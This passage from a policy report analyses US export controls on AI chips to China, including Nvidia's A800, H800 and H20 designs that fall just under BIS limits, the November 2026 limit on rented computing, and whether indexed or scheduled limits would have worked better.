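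The ceiling is harder to find for AI. For the Stanford study, engineers could say which computer they had used to design a submarine, and their answer could be expected to hold for a few years. An AI developer may need only a tenth as much computing to reach the same ability a year later, and nobody has published a list of dangerous abilities with the computing each one requires. The SCALE Act sets its limit from the floor alone, at no more than 10% above what China can make.

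Much more money is also at stake now. American exports of computers and components to China totaled $957.5 million in 2001, about 3% of such exports worldwide. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in a single quarter of 2026. A company with that much to gain has a stronger motive to supply optimistic forecasts than the computer makers had, and officials who rely on its figures would need the staff to check them.

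## What chipmakers did with the limits set since 2022

Computer makers in the 1990s responded to export limits mainly by lobbying for higher ones. Since 2022 Nvidia has also redesigned its AI chips for China to fall just outside each new limit. Nvidia has taken one to six months to release a compliant chip, and the US government has then taken seven to fourteen months to restrict it.

Officials intended the October 2022 limits to break with the indexed approach. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States could no longer use a "sliding scale" to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" and should seek as large a lead as possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security endorsed that policy in 2023 but accepted that it might need to re-evaluate its numerical limits over time.

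### The A800, the H800 and the H20

BIS's first AI chip rule, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence for chips that met both of two conditions. The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, had to be at least 4,800, and its connections to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992, and its links carried exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could avoid the rule by selling a chip that fell below either limit.

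Nvidia left the processor unchanged and slowed the links between chips. It had early notice of the limits, because in late August 2022 the US government sent it a letter requiring licences to export the A100, the H100 and any future chip that matched the A100 on both processing speed and link speed. In early November Nvidia confirmed that it was offering the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in March 2023. Its processing score was more than three times the limit, but its slower links kept it legal.

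Slow links hinder training because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually, but engineers can offset part of the delay by having the chips calculate while data travels. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. IFP, which favours stricter controls, blames officials for leaving the H800 on sale for nearly seven months.

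On 17 October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its interconnect bandwidth test with limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Nvidia's A800 and H800 exceeded the new TPP limit of 4,800. BIS also created a lower class of chips, which exporters could send to China without a licence only if they notified BIS first and it did not object. This class covered data-center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2.

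Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below 2,400, and a performance density of about 2.9, so it falls outside both classes. Its specifications were circulating within a month of the rule, and Chinese customers could order it by early February 2024. The table below compares Nvidia's three chips for China with the originals. The times run from Nvidia's confirmation of the A800 and H800, and from the first orders for the H20.

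| Chip | TPP | Links between chips, GB/s | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | From rule to chip | From chip to next restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | | |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | 1 month | 11 months |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | | |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | 5½ months | 7 months |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | 3½ months | 14 months |

Once BIS stopped limiting link speed, Nvidia restored the H20's links to the full speed of the H100's and cut the chip's arithmetic speed instead. Other companies also designed chips for the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) estimates that companies had legally shipped more than a million chips that "skirt the line", including AMD's MI308X and two versions of Intel's Gaudi.

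### Why a chip with a low score ran models well

Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text. For each token, a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each requires the chip to read 70 gigabytes and perform about 140 billion operations. An H20 can read that much data 57 times a second and an H100 48 times, so each can generate that many tokens a second for a single user. The H20's 19% lead is close to IFP's estimate that it is 20% faster at inference. Arithmetic is hardly a constraint here, since the H20 could do the calculations for about 2,100 tokens a second.

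The H20 loses this lead when a chip serves many people at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token. In this simplified model, the H20 is faster up to about 44 simultaneous users, and with 100 users the H100 is 2.3 times as fast. Long conversations help the H20, because the chip also has to read each user's stored conversation from memory. IFP's 20% therefore doesn't apply to every kind of service. But the H100's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's, so even with 100 users, TPP greatly understates the H20's usefulness.

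IFP reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had about 1.3 million H20s on order in April 2025, worth $16 billion. That order equals about 194,000 H100s by TPP, but about 1.55 million by memory bandwidth. An official who looked only at TPP would have underestimated the order's value for running models by up to a factor of eight.

The TPP limit did restrict the H20's processing performance, so a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 217,000 H20s, compared with 32,500 H100s. But developers were starting to use inference to create models as well as run them, by generating synthetic data and having models practise on problems. The H20 therefore became more useful for AI development after its launch, although neither the chip nor the limit had changed.

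### Memory controls and the April 2025 letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, published on 5 December 2024, added controls on high-bandwidth memory, as ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock* recounts. The bureau set the limit low enough to cover all such memory then in production. Huawei needed this memory for its own AI chips. The controls applied to memory sold separately but not to memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell H20 chips, each with 96 gigabytes of it.

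IFP proposed two ways to close this gap. BIS could restrict any data-center chip packaged with controlled memory, which would let it reuse existing definitions. Or it could add a memory bandwidth limit to those on TPP and performance density, which would be easier to adjust later. BIS used such a bandwidth limit in its January 2026 rule on H200 sales.

The government first stopped the H20 by letter. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. Since October 2022 BIS had restricted sales for Chinese supercomputers, which it defines as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop here is a speed of 10^15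 FLOP/s.)

IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach that limit. To stay below it, the three companies would have had to spread their order over almost 500 separate data centers, which IFP considered implausible. It thought Tencent had probably already built an H20 supercomputer. If so, the government had a limit on total computing that covered the H20 from the start but failed to enforce it.

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. In mid-July, about three months after the letter, the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales. Neither the H20 nor the published limits had changed, so the reversal was a political decision that no index of chip performance would have produced.

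Nvidia had meanwhile prepared another chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second. The government had reportedly set the limit at 1,400 in its April letters to chipmakers, and the Mast amendment would write that limit into law.

### The limit on rented computing

None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2025 that ByteDance and others had "unfettered access" to chips abroad through cloud companies. It counted about 3 gigawatts of data centers under construction in Malaysia alone. One exporter had warned BIS about such rentals in comments on the October 2022 rule. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. It did not restrict rentals until November 2026.

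The new limit of 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP) for Chinese and other embargoed customers applies to data centers anywhere in the world if the chip supplier knows they will exceed it. It also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case and exempts systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

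An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips among several connected buildings. BIS counts data centers as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese companies from the rest.

The number of chips needed to exceed the limit is 12,000,000 divided by the chip's TPP, rounded up. For the H200, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is 757.96, so the 758th chip takes a data center over the limit. The next table gives this number for other chips, along with their approximate early prices and the resulting cluster's 16-bit speed.

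| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Price of those chips | Combined 16-bit speed, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | $29 million | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | $23 million | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Not calculated | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | $12 million | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 201 | $8 million | 5.0 × 10^17 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | Not published | 3.4 × 10^17 |

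The number of chips a customer can rent under the limit falls ninefold from the H200 to Rubin, even if the limit is not amended. From the A100 to the B200, the lower count only means that fewer chips do the same work. The B300 and Rubin get their scores from 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a customer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic loses computing power under the same limit, and could rent less than half as much on Rubin as on the H200.

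How BIS scores Rubin could also determine whether a single rack needs a licence. If each chip scores 140,000, a rack of 72 has an aggregate TPP of 10,080,000, which is below the limit. If BIS counted Rubin's higher 4-bit speed, each chip would score 200,000 and the rack would exceed the limit at 14,400,000.

The limit is low compared with the computing power used in the largest training runs, but it still allows substantial training. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million H800 hours. A data center with 757 H800s, just under the limit, could repeat that run in about five months. BIS's limit is about 1.5% of the 790 million TPP that the AI diffusion rule would have allowed most countries.

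Because the limit applies to each data center or linked group, a Chinese company could in principle rent just under the maximum from several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because chips at different sites could not exchange results quickly enough. It would work much better for running finished models (inference), because each site can answer different users independently. Aggregate TPP also doesn't account for the H200's faster memory, which helps with inference. BIS has closed the rental gap mainly for training and still leaves more room for inference, as it did with the H20.

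### Would an index have caught these products?

An index tied to American chips would not have caught the A800 or H800. Both fell outside the controls because their links to other chips were slow, so changing the 4,800 limit on processing speed would have made no difference to the H800. If the limit on link speed had trailed Nvidia's newest chip by one generation, it would have stayed at 600 gigabytes per second while the H100 was the newest and risen to 900 with Blackwell. To catch the two chips, BIS would have had to lower that limit to 400 or, as it eventually did, control chips by processing speed alone.

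An index based on American chips would have weakened the control in the H20's case. With a one-generation lag, the TPP limit would have been 4,992 when the H20 appeared and 15,832 after Blackwell shipped. A limit tied to Huawei's chips could have blocked exports of the H20, but only if it included memory bandwidth, because the H20's TPP is well below that of Huawei's 910C.

A limit that fell as algorithms improved would have done better by making the H20 more expensive to use, but it would not have removed the chip's main advantage. Suppose BIS had cut the limit from 2,400 to 800 in October 2024, a threefold reduction in a year. The H20 would have been well above the new limit, but Nvidia could have disabled two-thirds of the chip's arithmetic and left its memory alone. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the modified chip would still write 57 tokens a second for one user, though it would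 start to slow down at about 12 users instead of 37.

The A800, H800 and H20 were a problem because Nvidia could reduce the property that BIS measured and preserve others that buyers valued. Products just under a limit don't prove that the limit has failed, because if a chip's usefulness depended only on TPP, the H20 would have been worth about 15% of an H100 to a Chinese buyer, and BIS would have achieved what it intended. If BIS had required chips to stay below separate limits on processing speed, memory bandwidth and links between chips, the H800 would have failed on speed and the H20 on memory, even if those limits had never changed.

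Age contributed to the H20 failure, but it made the choice of which chip property to limit outdated more than the number itself. IFP points out that inference was a small part of frontier AI development when BIS designed its controls. It thinks industry researchers knew by mid-2024 how important chips like the H20 would become, and it recommended a government team to warn officials of such changes. MTOPS had a similar problem with linked computers in the 1990s. A formula can update a memory bandwidth limit once the rule includes one, but someone first has to notice that memory bandwidth matters.

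An index would not have affected rentals, because no limit on them existed, and it would not have settled questions about who owns the buyer. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the US government issued guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, which existing rules already barred from freely buying advanced chips. Lawyers regarded the guidance mainly as a clarification.

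### Sudden changes, schedules and stockpiles

Exporters complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had imposed the October 2022 rule without enough consultation or time for companies to prepare. One said that companies had to check tens of millions of items for compliance. Another asked for a longer delay before such rules took effect and said that BIS had not seemed ready to explain the rule. BIS replied that it had consulted its industry advisory committees but had to act quickly. It argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

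BIS gave exporters 30 days before most of the October 2023 rule took effect, but within a week of announcing the rule, the government told Nvidia to stop selling the affected chips immediately. The government said it had revised the controls in response to exporters' comments and its own experience of enforcing them, and that the changes would make them more effective and less burdensome.

The complaints have continued under President Trump. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found "mixed signals" in January 2026, when the administration reopened a route for H200 sales while Congress was considering limits on remote access. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued the November rule without prior notice and comment. The bureau's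 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) cited rapid advances in cloud computing as the reason for the change, and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. In Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

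A published schedule would spare companies some of these surprises, but it would also let chip designers see future limits and design to them. Fixed limits already give designers a target, as the H20 and RTX 6000D show, and Nvidia's response times suggest that a schedule would help them only a little more. With six weeks' warning from the August 2022 letter, Nvidia had the A800 ready a month after the rule. It took three and a half months to start taking orders for the H20. Even if a schedule had saved all of that time, the gain would have been small compared with the 14 months the government took to restrict the chip.

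Buyers would respond differently to a rising schedule than to a falling one. If a higher limit next year will let a company buy three times as much computing for the same money, waiting may be worthwhile. The company would do no computing for a year, but by month 18 it would catch up with a rival that bought at once, and it would be ahead after that. A company would still buy now if it had to launch a product within a year or did not trust Washington to raise the limit as promised.

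A falling limit gives buyers a strong reason to stockpile. Plans for the December 2024 memory controls leaked nearly six months early, and Huawei used the time to accumulate a year's supply, according to IFP. Customers who rent computing cannot store chip time, but a developer can rush a training run and keep the finished model. Data centers that already supplied Chinese customers above the November 2026 limit have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027, which is long enough for a large run. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had also reported the plan in advance, saying that officials might share it with industry as soon as September.

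BIS could announce increases in advance and make reductions without notice. That would limit stockpiling, but a sudden reduction could still leave chipmakers with chips they were not allowed to sell, so they could not fully rely on the schedule. BIS could protect them by exempting orders placed before a reduction, but buyers would then have a reason to place very large orders early. Such an exemption would have covered about 1.3 million chips when the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025.
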